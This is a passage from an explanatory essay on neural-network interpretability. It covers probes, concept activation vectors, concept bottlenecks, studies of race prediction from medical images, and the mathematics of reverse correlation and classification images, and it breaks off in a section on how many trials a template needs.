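# Finding what a model represents without choosing the concepts in advance

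## Named concepts and the features they can miss

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. Most of their methods require a person to choose a property, such as whether a photo shows stripes or whether a sentence is in French, and then check whether the network represents it. This can work well for the chosen properties, but it gives no information about anything else the network might have learned.

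Two other kinds of method try to work without a list of concepts. Reverse correlation, which researchers first used on brains and human observers, feeds a system randomly varied inputs and uses its responses to infer the pattern that drives them. Dictionary learning breaks the numbers inside a network into recurring parts without labels, mostly with a type of network called a sparse autoencoder. Both still involve some human choices, and both usually need more data or computation than a simple check for a named property. Whether the extra data or computation is worthwhile depends on how badly a list of concepts can go wrong.

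### Activations, features and concepts

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units (also called neurons). A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer of 400 units produces 400 numbers, which define a point in a 400-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mix of units.

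A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and that can affect its output. A concept is a property that people can state in words. The two only partly overlap. A network that sorts photos of vehicles may well compute something close to "has wheels", and it may also compute some relation between the colours of neighbouring pixels that no language has a word for.

Researchers use the terms "feature" and "concept" loosely. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for the number a unit produces and "concept" for what people can describe in words. They also point out that a single unit in a language model tends to respond to many concepts at once. This is a large part of why many methods look for directions in the space of activations.

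### Methods that take a concept as an input

The simplest of these methods is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled concept from a model's activations. To test for "French", an investigator collects sentences, labels each one French or not, runs them through the model and records the activations at some layer. They then train the classifier to predict the label from the activations and score it on sentences it has not seen. If it beats chance, the concept is readable at that layer.

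A concept activation vector starts the same way and goes a step further. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's output for a class such as "zebra". The user gathers pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector *v* at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photo one then computes how the network's zebra score *h* would change if its activation *a* moved a tiny step along *v*:

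S = ∇h(a) · v

The final score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

That check guards against meaningless vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector means what its label suggests. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO pictures included suits and ties. A set of examples always has properties besides the one the user had in mind. Kim and colleagues also acknowledged that an interpretation of this kind may leave parts of the model's internal state unexplained and cannot cover every human concept.

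Concept bottleneck models build the list of concepts into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human annotations. The layers after it take only those units as input. When all the layers are trained together, training minimises the task error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. They used 10 clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell apart 200 species of bird. A user can overwrite a concept ("there is no bone spur here") and see how the grade changes.

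The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On knees, the jointly trained bottleneck had a slightly lower error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on the severity scale), and on birds it misclassified 19.9% of photos against 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the same concepts from the standard networks. The probes did clearly worse than the bottlenecks, with an average error of 0.68 on the knee concepts against about 0.53. So a network that wasn't trained to use the clinicians' concepts graded knees nearly as well, even though those concepts were harder to read from it. The probes could measure this poor fit but couldn't show what the network had learned instead.

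Even a network with a concept bottleneck can represent more than its named concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the unit encodes. In the worst case, a unit labelled "bone spur" could encode the entire X-ray and still meet the training objective. The paper proposes penalizing any information about the input that a unit holds beyond its concept. This makes the labels more accurate, but people still have to supply them.

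Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where the concept is an input, such as concept detection or steering a model towards a stated topic, from tasks where it is an output, such as finding what makes readers click on a headline. Koh and colleagues took their list of concepts from experts. Some recent bottleneck models get theirs from a language model, which makes the list longer and cheaper, but it still has to exist before training starts.

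### Readable, used, and best described

Suppose a probe for "French" reaches 95% accuracy on some layer. We would need further evidence to show that the model uses the language of the sentence at that point, and separate evidence to show that "French" is what this part of the model responds to.

Information is readable if the activations contain it in a form that the classifier can extract, and it is used if it goes on to affect the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between everything an investigator can decode and what later computations actually decode, and cites human vision as a parallel. Investigators can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

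Researchers have found this gap in networks by altering the activations and watching the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies tiny language models that learned to match brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, yet removing that information had almost no effect on performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports failures in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activations that belong to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a larger separation in a conversational model, where the other speaker's expertise was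 most readable at layer 8 but affected the output only past the model's midpoint. These are small models or single cases, so they don't tell us how common the gap is, but they do show that a good probe score doesn't prove the network uses the concept. The score may not even reflect the concept, since *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews cases where probes had picked up the format of the task instead.

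It is an even stronger claim that a concept is the best description of what the model uses. A model might use something that goes along with French, such as accented letters, and a test of whether it uses "French" could still come out positive, because changing the language also changes the accents. Ruling this out requires comparing "French" with alternative descriptions, and an investigator with a list can compare only the alternatives on it.

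### Simulations with a known answer

Nobody knows the right answer for a brain or a large model, so it is hard to tell how far this can mislead a careful person. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, avoided this problem by running typical neuroscience experiments on a network whose task they had chosen. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The network was weak, with an accuracy of about 53% where guessing gives 10%, but it had one output unit per class, so they knew what each unit was for.

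They first imitated an experimenter who records from the truck unit without knowing what it is. With all ten classes in the test set, it looked like a truck unit, since whether a picture showed a truck explained 61% of the variance in its response. Then they removed the trucks. Among the remaining nine classes, the unit responded most to automobiles, with 30% of the variance explained and a p-value below 0.001. An experimenter with only those pictures would have reported an automobile unit, and no statistical test on the data would have revealed a problem. The unit does respond to automobiles, but "truck" describes it better, and the experimenter would have had no truck pictures with which to test that.

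Bae and colleagues next pasted two faint veterinary hospital logos into the pictures, one into the cats and the other into the dogs, and trained the network again. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose from 38% to 78%. (The first figure is below 50% presumably because the network could still answer with any of the ten classes.) Someone who had not noticed the logos would conclude that the second network had learned much more about cats and dogs. But when they traced the weights back from the output units to the pixels, they found that the logos accounted for most of the response. The named concept "cat" is worse than second best here, since it predicts the unit's activity only because every cat picture contains a logo.

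In another simulation, Bae and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of the 20-unit last hidden layer to separate 900 pictures of cats from 900 pictures of other things. The probe correctly classified 82% of 100 new cat pictures, while the network itself recognised only 28% of cats. A naive reading is that the layer contains far more information about cats than the network uses.

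They attribute the gap to different baselines. The classifier chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%, while the network chose among ten, so guessing would score 10%. This is correct but explains only part of the gap, because the classifier still covered 64% of the distance from chance to a perfect score and the network only 20%. Part of the rest probably comes from the scoring. The test pictures were all cats, so a classifier that always answered "cat" would have scored 100%. The classifier was also trained on as many cats as non-cats, which would not have discouraged it from labelling a blurry dog as a cat. Judging it would require the number of false alarms, which the 82% doesn't include. When Bae and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much better network, ResNet18, the classifier scored 91% and the network 85%, so the illusion was largest where the network was poor.

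The last simulation shows what happens when the experimenter's concept is too coarse. It models a population of neurons that respond to individual breeds, and an experimenter who counts every dog as the same stimulus. Among the neurons for dogs, responses to this "same" stimulus had an average correlation of 0.275, compared with 0.099 for neurons that responded to dogs without distinguishing breeds. The difference comes from the neurons' responses to breed, but an experimenter who doesn't distinguish breeds would attribute it to shared noise.

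Bae and colleagues set up each of these problems deliberately, so their work is more a demonstration than a discovery. But a missing category, an unnoticed cue, a badly matched baseline or a label that is too coarse could occur in almost any study that uses probes.

### Patients' race in medical images

A list of concepts can omit one that a model is able to detect because people assume the data doesn't reveal it. Radiologists generally assume that one cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to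 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray results held up on images from hospitals that were not used in training.

Gichoya and colleagues then searched for the cue the networks were using. They tested how well race could be predicted from body-mass index alone (AUC 0.55), the patients' diagnoses (at most 0.61), and breast density together with age (0.61). A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, while the networks scored above 0.95. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove bone density information barely changed the networks' performance. In most cases, they did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. After one kind of filtering, the radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the network could still predict race from it. The researchers could not isolate any specific image feature that was responsible.

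Each of those tests began with a guess about what the cue might be. The researchers knew which concept the networks predicted, because they had supplied it as a label. They didn't know what in the image indicated that concept, and they could only look for it by testing a list of candidates.

Later work has found parts of the answer, which differ between kinds of image. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the signal might lie in the grey levels of the pixels and not in the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that it partly does. A model can identify race from the histogram alone, which counts the pixels at each brightness but doesn't record where they are. Gichoya and colleagues had tried something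 similar with average pixel values for different tissues, and got 0.5, no better than guessing. Sutariya and Petersen also cite evidence that the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine contributes a good deal.

In heart scans, the cues to race are mostly outside the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched for age and sex. Their network classified race with 95.9% accuracy from the full image, but with only 55.4% accuracy when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. When they blurred the heart and kept the rest, accuracy was 91.3%. Heat maps highlighted the fat under the skin and scanning artefacts, such as faint echoes of the body's outline.

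For ultrasound, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found much weaker prediction of race, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.71 at a second hospital. By changing how age or sex was distributed across racial groups in the training data, they raised the AUC for race from 0.53 to 0.85. Their networks could evidently infer race from age and sex, which are easy to detect in images of the heart. This explanation probably doesn't extend to chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and build together predicted race far less well than the networks did.

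Whether a network that diagnoses disease *uses* race is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Gichoya and colleagues thought that models appear to use it. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) likewise concluded that networks can exploit demographic features as shortcuts when they label medical images. Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious. They trained a probe for race on a network that had learned to diagnose chest diseases and got an AUC of only 0.64. They also cite earlier work in which such networks encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs did.

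Lee and colleagues also trained a probe for race on the activations of networks that trace the outline of the heart. It was right about 95% of the time, even for networks trained only on images of White people or only on images of Black people. Those networks could not have learned to tell the two groups apart, so the probe must have been detecting ordinary differences between images that pass through almost any image network. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to distinguish race. The networks may still be biased, since training on cropped images reduced the gap in their performance between the groups without closing it.

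### Two senses of "unknown"

The cases so far include two different situations. In the first, the concept is familiar, but nobody thought to test it. Trucks are an example, and so are the logos, once somebody points them out. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in this sense. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. In the second situation, the feature is unnamed, meaning that the investigator had no word or label for it before the search. The language may have no word for some of these features.

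If a familiar concept was overlooked, a longer list might include it, and once a search has found it, anyone can confirm it with an ordinary probe. A property that has no name can't appear on a list of named concepts, however long the list is. A search has to return it in some other form, as a pattern of pixels, a direction among activations or a set of examples, and someone then has to decide what to call it.

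The line between the two is blurry. "Grey-level histogram" names a whole family of properties, and it may take a graph to show which difference between histograms separates the groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) mentions networks that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, and others that use photographs of the retina to predict blood pressure and smoking. Pain and smoking are familiar words, but whatever in the knee or retina allows the prediction might be one nameable thing, several, or something that people can only point to.

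### Where human choice enters

Bae and colleagues quote the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who objects to "outside-in" research, in which researchers take terms people have invented and look for brain mechanisms to match. He would rather start from brain activity and explain that. The methods that search without a concept list are attempts at something similar for neural networks. All of them still depend on the investigator's choices, which can affect the results in at least four places.

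The choice of inputs limits what a method can find, because no method can reveal a model's response to something the model is never shown, as with the missing trucks. Random noise avoids choosing among trucks and automobiles, but someone still decides whether to randomise pixels, shapes or words, and each choice makes different findings possible. Dictionary learning also depends on the images or texts that supply the activations.

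Labels are the most obvious place where researchers choose concepts in advance. A probe depends entirely on its labels, which are rarely as natural as they look. Gichoya and colleagues studied Asian, Black and White patients. They left out Hispanic patients because hospitals had recorded that group in different ways, and Native American patients because there were too few. Reverse correlation needs no labels for its noise, but a person must choose the unit or decision whose response is used to sort the noise. Training a dictionary requires neither labels nor a chosen response.

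Mathematical assumptions are easier to overlook. A linear probe finds only what a flat boundary can separate. The basic form of reverse correlation looks for a single pattern of weights, as if the system were a simple filter. Dictionary learning assumes that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a larger set, and the investigator chooses the size of the set and how many directions go into each sum. It will return a set of directions even if the model does not work that way.

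In this kind of search, features are usually found first and named afterwards. Peng and colleagues describe the common routine for dictionaries, which contain far too many candidate features for people to inspect. A language model receives texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that don't, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A second pass labels fresh texts with that concept and scores it by how well the labels agree with the activations. But a person or language model proposing a concept can use only existing words, so a feature with no word for it will get either a poor score or the name of a similar concept, much as the truck unit was mistaken for an automobile unit.

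## Estimating a template from responses to noise

In a reverse correlation experiment, an investigator picks a response, such as a person answering "yes" or a unit in a network becoming active. The investigator then gives the system many samples of noise and compares those that produced the response with those that didn't. If a pixel tended to be bright when the response occurred, brightness at that pixel probably made the response more likely. This inference doesn't work with ordinary photographs because their properties are correlated, as the veterinary logos were with the cats. In noise that varies every pixel independently, pixels are correlated only by chance.

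The usual aim is to estimate a system's template. If the system acts as a linear filter, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the template is the pattern of weights that best describes what it responds to. A classification image is an estimate of the template, made by averaging noise samples according to the response each one produced.

### Tones, lines and imagined letters

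The method entered psychology through research on hearing. In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) traces it to 1965, when he was a graduate student looking for a thesis topic. In a standard experiment of the time, people listened to noise and reported whether it contained a faint tone. The heads of his laboratory suggested that he tape-record the sounds and look for what distinguished the trials on which people said "yes". This failed at first because the tones were too faint for him to find in the digitized recordings. He then narrowed the band of the noise, played each tape repeatedly to average the listener's ratings, and reduced each sound to the energy that passed through a filter tuned to the tone.

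The output of a very narrow filter correlated best with the ratings when the tone was present, but a wider filter did better when the tone was absent. No single linear filter could account for both results.

In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tapes with noise that a computer built from known frequency components, and regressed the listeners' ratings on the energy of each component. A 1975 study extended this to time as well as frequency. *FastACI* (Osses, Le Bagousse and Varnet, 2025), which describes a software toolbox for such experiments, summarises the results and replicates the 1975 study. The largest weight was at the frequency of the tone, and there were negative weights at the frequencies on either side and just before the tone began. Listeners were apparently comparing the energy at the tone's frequency with the energy around it, a comparison the experimenters had not built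 into the task.

Ahumada's first visual classification image, from 1996, came from 1,600 noisy displays that he judged himself. Each display contained two short lines end to end, with the right-hand line either level with the left-hand one or one pixel higher. The left-hand line never moved, so an ideal observer would have ignored it, but his classification image surprisingly had weights on both sides. He presumably had to compare the lines because he wasn't certain exactly where they were on the screen. A follow-up study tried to establish whether observers judge such displays by orientation or by local position, but its classification images were compatible with both theories. A template describes which inputs matter and in which direction, and more than one mechanism can produce the same template.

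Physiologists were developing the same idea for neurons, and de Boer and Kuyper described it in 1968 under the name "triggered correlation". The experimenter plays a neuron a randomly varying stimulus, such as a flickering light, and takes the stretch of stimulus **s**ᵢ that came just before each of the neuron's N spikes. The average of these stretches is the spike-triggered average:

STA = (1/N) Σᵢ **s**ᵢ

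The method is called "reverse" correlation because the analysis runs backwards from response to stimulus. In *Seeing patterns in the noise* (2003), Simoncelli interprets the neural and psychological versions in much the same way, as linear descriptions of whatever generates the response.

All the psychological experiments described so far had a real signal on some trials. Gosselin and Schyns used no signal in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), which was inspired by the faces people see in clouds. They showed people white noise and asked whether it contained the letter S. It never did, but the participants firmly believed that they sometimes saw one. *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation* (Compton, Roop and colleagues, 2022) reports that three people took part in the experiment over two weeks and that each pixel took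 one of two values at random. Each person judged 20,000 images. When Gosselin and Schyns compared the images that got a "yes" with those that got a "no", an S emerged for every participant, according to *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023). A second experiment did the same for a smile on a face.

The S could not have come from the stimuli, so it must have come from the participants. The experimenters chose the concept in advance by telling participants to look for an S, but they did not specify its shape, which they recovered for each person from the responses. Gosselin and Schyns also smoothed the raw averages, which assumes that any very fine detail is error and not part of the letter a person has in mind.

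### The procedure

A basic experiment has five steps.

1. Choose the response to explain. It can be a yes/no answer, a spike count, the activation of a unit or the class that a network assigns.
2. Draw a noise pattern **n**, usually by giving each pixel an independent value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This is white noise.
3. Present the noise, either alone or added to a signal, and record the response. One noisy input and its response make one trial.
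4. After many trials, sort the noise patterns by response and average each group pixel by pixel.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

When the stimuli are pure noise, there are only two groups, and the classification image is

**c** = n̄(yes) − n̄(no)

where n̄ stands for the average noise pattern in a group. When a signal is present on some trials, there are four groups: hits (signal present, answer "yes"), misses (present, "no"), false alarms (absent, "yes") and correct rejections (absent, "no"). The formula becomes

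**c** = [n̄(false alarm) − n̄(correct rejection)] + [n̄(hit) − n̄(miss)]

Only the noise goes into these averages. If the experimenter averaged the full stimuli, the signal would appear in the result because people say "yes" more often when it is there. The formula also works for two different signals, with one treated as "absent". *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, applies the formula to a binary classifier trained to tell two digits apart.

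Within each pair of brackets, the two averages have opposite signs because the noise over all trials with a given signal averages to about zero. Any excess in the "yes" group must therefore be matched by a deficit in the "no" group. Ahumada admits that adding the two pairs with equal weight was at first an arbitrary decision. He later showed that it is nearly optimal when both kinds of trial are equally common and people make errors equally often on each. Otherwise, the kind of trial that is more frequent or produces more errors should get more weight.

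*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) explains that, with enough trials, one can estimate a decision function that separates the two classes and makes the same errors as the observer. Matching the errors matters because a function that gave only correct answers would describe the task rather than the observer.

### Why averaging recovers a linear template

Suppose an observer has a template **w**, scaled to length one, and answers "yes" when the weighted sum **w**·**g** of the stimulus **g** exceeds a criterion b. The stimulus is the signal plus the noise **n**. The signal contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so only **w**·**n** varies between trials.

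Any noise pattern is the sum of two parts, one that lies along the template and one at right angles to it:

**n** = (**w**·**n**)**w** + **n**⊥

The observer's answer depends only on the first part. For white Gaussian noise the two parts are also statistically independent, so sorting the trials by answer does nothing to **n**⊥, and it averages to zero in every group. The first part doesn't average to zero, because "yes" trials are those on which **w**·**n** was high. The expected noise in each group is therefore a number times **w**:

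E[**n** | signal, response] = v **w**

v is positive for "yes" groups and negative for "no" groups, so all four terms in the formula contribute in the same direction. If the noise has standard deviation one and the observer gives the group's response with probability p, the size of v is φ(Z(p))/p. Here Z(p) is the point that cuts off a fraction p of a standard Gaussian, and φ(Z(p)) is the height of the Gaussian curve at that point.

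This explains why, in Ahumada's first images, the averages from error trials looked clearer than those from correct trials, a result that had puzzled him. If an observer gives false alarms on 25% of the trials without a signal, the template appears with a strength of about 1.27 in the false-alarm average and about 0.42 in the correct-rejection average. The correct-rejection image has less random error because it averages three times as many trials, but the false-alarm image is still about 1.7 times as clear.

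People also often give different answers to the same image on different occasions. Ahumada models this as a criterion that varies randomly with variance γ², and finds that it multiplies v by 1/√(1 + γ²) but leaves the direction of the average unchanged. For example, if the variation inside the observer is as large as the variation from the noise, the template has 71% of the strength it would otherwise have and takes more trials to see. A trained network that always gives the same output for the same input has no internal noise of this kind.

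### An example with four pixels

For example, an observer might add pixels 1 and 2, subtract pixel 3, ignore pixel 4, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. The observer's template is then (1, 1, −1, 0), which the experimenter doesn't know. To keep the sums easy, each pixel is either +1 (bright) or −1 (dark), and there are eight trials of pure noise.

| Trial | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total | Answer |
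|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | no |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |

The experimenter sees only the pixels and the answers. Pixel 1 was bright on three of the four "yes" trials and dark on one, so its "yes" average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Averaging each pixel this way gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0) for "yes" and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0) for "no". Subtracting the "no" averages from the "yes" averages gives (1, 1, −1, 0), which is the template.

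The estimate is exact only because these eight trials include every combination of the first three pixels once. Noise in a real experiment is less balanced. If the experiment had stopped after trial 6, the "no" average would have been (−1, 0, 1, 0) and the classification image (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0). Pixel 2 would have seemed a third as important as pixel 1, although the observer gives them equal weight.

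The example also departs from the proof by using two-valued noise. This is harmless here, but with a template of (3, 1, −1, 0), pixel 1 would determine the answer on every trial. The classification image from the same eight patterns would be (2, 0, 0, 0), which misses the weights on pixels 2 and 3, and more trials would not help. Gaussian noise avoids this because pixel 1 is sometimes close to zero, and the smaller weights then determine the answer. Two-valued noise is much safer in an image with hundreds of pixels, none of which dominates, because the weighted sum of so many independent values is close to Gaussian.

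### Responses that are not linear

Few interesting systems are linear, and a deep network certainly isn't. But the average still has a definite meaning for almost any response, as long as the noise is Gaussian. Let f(**n**) be the expected response to noise pattern **n**. For a yes/no answer this is the probability of "yes", and for a unit it is the activation. The gradient ∇f(**n**) lists how much f would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For white Gaussian noise,

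E[**n** f(**n**)] = σ² E[∇f(**n**)]

The left side is the average of the noise patterns, each multiplied by the response it produced. The right side is the average gradient multiplied by the variance of the noise. Statisticians call this Stein's identity, after Charles Stein.

The proof for one pixel takes two lines. The Gaussian density q(n) has the property that n q(n) = −σ² q′(n). Substituting this into the average and integrating by parts moves the derivative from q to f:

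∫ n f(n) q(n) dn = −σ² ∫ f(n) q′(n) dn = σ² ∫ f′(n) q(n) dn

With many pixels, the same argument applies to each pixel in turn while the others stay fixed. The function f can be very complicated, as long as it does not grow too fast. It can even have a sharp threshold, in which case the gradient is concentrated at the boundary between "yes" and "no", and the average is taken over that boundary.

The classification image from pure noise is a rescaled version of the same quantity. If the observer answers "yes" on a fraction p of the trials, then

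E[**c**] = σ² E[∇f(**n**)] / (p(1 − p))

So the image shows the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the response, on average over the noise. This direction is the template for a linear observer, but for other systems its meaning depends on the form of f.

In the easiest case, the system computes a single weighted sum and passes it through a curve, f(**n**) = h(**w**·**n**), as in a neuron whose firing rate cannot fall below zero. The gradient is then h′(**w**·**n**)**w**, which always lies along **w**, so averaging recovers the template even though the response isn't linear. This works as long as the slope h′ doesn't average to zero, which is true of any curve that rises throughout. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) presented a method of this kind for visual neurons, designed to work despite a common nonlinearity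 in their responses.

If a unit responds to either of two patterns, **w**₁ or **w**₂, the average gradient is a blend of the two, so the classification image shows both patterns at once. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the unit needs them together. If a unit responds equally to a pattern and its photographic negative, the gradients cancel and the image is blank, however strong the response.

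Simoncelli describes an experiment by Neri and Heeger in which people watched short movies of nine frames, each made of eleven vertical bars of random brightness, and reported whether the central bar of the middle frame had been bright. An ideal observer would have used only that bar, but the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages had a bright region spread over several frames with dark regions on either side, an arrangement also found in neurons early in the visual system. People were also more likely to say "yes" when the central bars of the earliest frames were very bright or very dark. A difference of averages can't reveal this effect because the bright and dark cases cancel.

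Stein's identity also connects noise experiments with the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues. Their score keeps only the part of a gradient along a direction the user chooses, whereas reverse correlation estimates the whole average gradient, so the user doesn't have to choose a direction in advance. However, reverse correlation averages the gradient over noise, and the network may behave differently on real photographs.

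An investigator with access to a network's weights can compute the gradient at each noise pattern and take their mean, which on average gives the same template as the noise method. The noise method needs only inputs and outputs. It also works on a final decision such as "cat" or "not cat", for which the gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to the input rarely flips the decision.

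### Correlated noise and regression

The results so far assume that the pixels vary independently. Experimenters often prefer noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, because it looks more like a natural texture. Simple averaging is then misleading, since a pixel the system ignores can look important because it varies with one the system uses.

An example with two pixels shows the problem. Suppose each has variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the observer uses only pixel 1, so the template is (1, 0). When pixel 1 is bright, pixel 2 tends to be bright too. The averages therefore give an image proportional to (1, 0.5), which makes pixel 2 seem half as important as pixel 1.

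The remedy follows from the general form of Stein's identity. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Then

E[**n** f(**n**)] = Σ E[∇f(**n**)]

The correlations have multiplied the average gradient by Σ, so multiplying the result by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ undoes the damage. In the example,

Σ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (4/3) × [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

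where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (1, 0.5) by Σ⁻¹ gives (4/3) × (0.75, 0) = (1, 0), and pixel 2 drops out.

*Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014) used this correction when people had to detect a faint blurred spot against several textures, ranging from white noise to cloudy patterns with most of their variation at coarse scales. Abbey and Eckstein multiplied the noise from each trial by Σ⁻¹ and then applied the four-way formula. They note that this gives an unbiased estimate of the template if the observer uses a linear one, but they call that a strong assumption and say the estimate may be distorted if it doesn't hold.

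The corrected average is also the answer to a familiar statistical problem. Put the noise patterns into a matrix X, with one row per trial and one column per pixel, and the responses into a list y, coded as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Least-squares regression looks for the pixel weights β whose weighted sums come closest to the responses, and its solution is

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Divided by the number of trials, Xᵀy is the response-weighted average of the noise and XᵀX is the noise's measured covariance matrix, provided the noise and the responses both average to zero (otherwise one subtracts their averages first). Regression is therefore the same calculation as averaging and then correcting for covariance. When the pixels are uncorrelated, XᵀX is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and has no effect on the pattern, so researchers often leave it out, as Compton and colleagues explain.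 Roop and colleagues likewise treat the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages as a simplified regression.

The neural version simplifies in the same way. According to the textbook chapter *Neural Encoding II* (2000), the filter that best predicts a neuron's firing rate from white noise is the neuron's spike-triggered average times its mean firing rate, divided by the stimulus variance.

In a finite experiment, even independent pixels will be slightly correlated by chance. Regression corrects for these correlations because XᵀX includes them, whereas a correction based on the covariance the experimenter intended does not. However, XᵀX has an inverse only if there are at least as many trials as pixels, and the estimate can be very unstable when there are barely enough.

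Inverting the covariance can also amplify errors. If the noise varied little at fine scales, the experiment contains little information about the template's fine detail, and the correction multiplies a small, error-ridden signal by a large number. Ridge regression, a common remedy, adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. This pulls uncertain weights towards zero, so the investigator assumes that large weights are unlikely unless the data clearly support them.

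### What the experimenter has still chosen

The experimenter's choice of response determines the template. If Gosselin and Schyns had asked about another letter, the same 20,000 noise images would have produced a different template, because people would have sorted them differently. A unit in a network doesn't need verbal instructions, since its activation can serve as the response, so the method relies less on concepts chosen in advance when applied to networks than it did in the S experiment. But if the model represents a feature as a mix of many units, the template of any single unit may not correspond to any particular feature.

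The template can also show only the kinds of variation that the experimenter puts into the noise. Ahumada and Lovell described each sound by the energy of its frequency components, so their weights could not show whether listeners also used the timing of the waves within it. Each of Neri and Heeger's bars had a single brightness from top to bottom, so their template could not vary along a bar. The template also depends on the strength of the noise and the signal it is added to, because the average gradient covers only the inputs that the noise reaches. Osses and colleagues note that the experimenter chooses much else, including the task, the number of targets and the statistical method for estimating the weights.

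Randomising every pixel separately rules out the fewest patterns in advance, but it also requires estimating the most weights, one for each pixel. Each trial may provide only one yes-or-no response for estimating them.

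## How many trials a template needs

A template for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, and each yes/no answer provides at most one bit of information about them. The number of trials needed depends on how accurate the estimate has to be. We can measure accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimated template and the true one. The cosine is 1 if the two patterns differ only in overall strength and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For patterns whose weights average to zero, it equals their correlation.

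### The expected match

Suppose a linear observer has a template **w** of length one and receives external white Gaussian noise **n**, with standard deviation one at each of d inputs. The observer answers "yes" when **w**·**n** plus some internal noise is positive, so half the answers are "yes". The share of the variance in this sum that comes from the external noise is ρ². If y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the estimate of the template is the average of y**n** over N trials.

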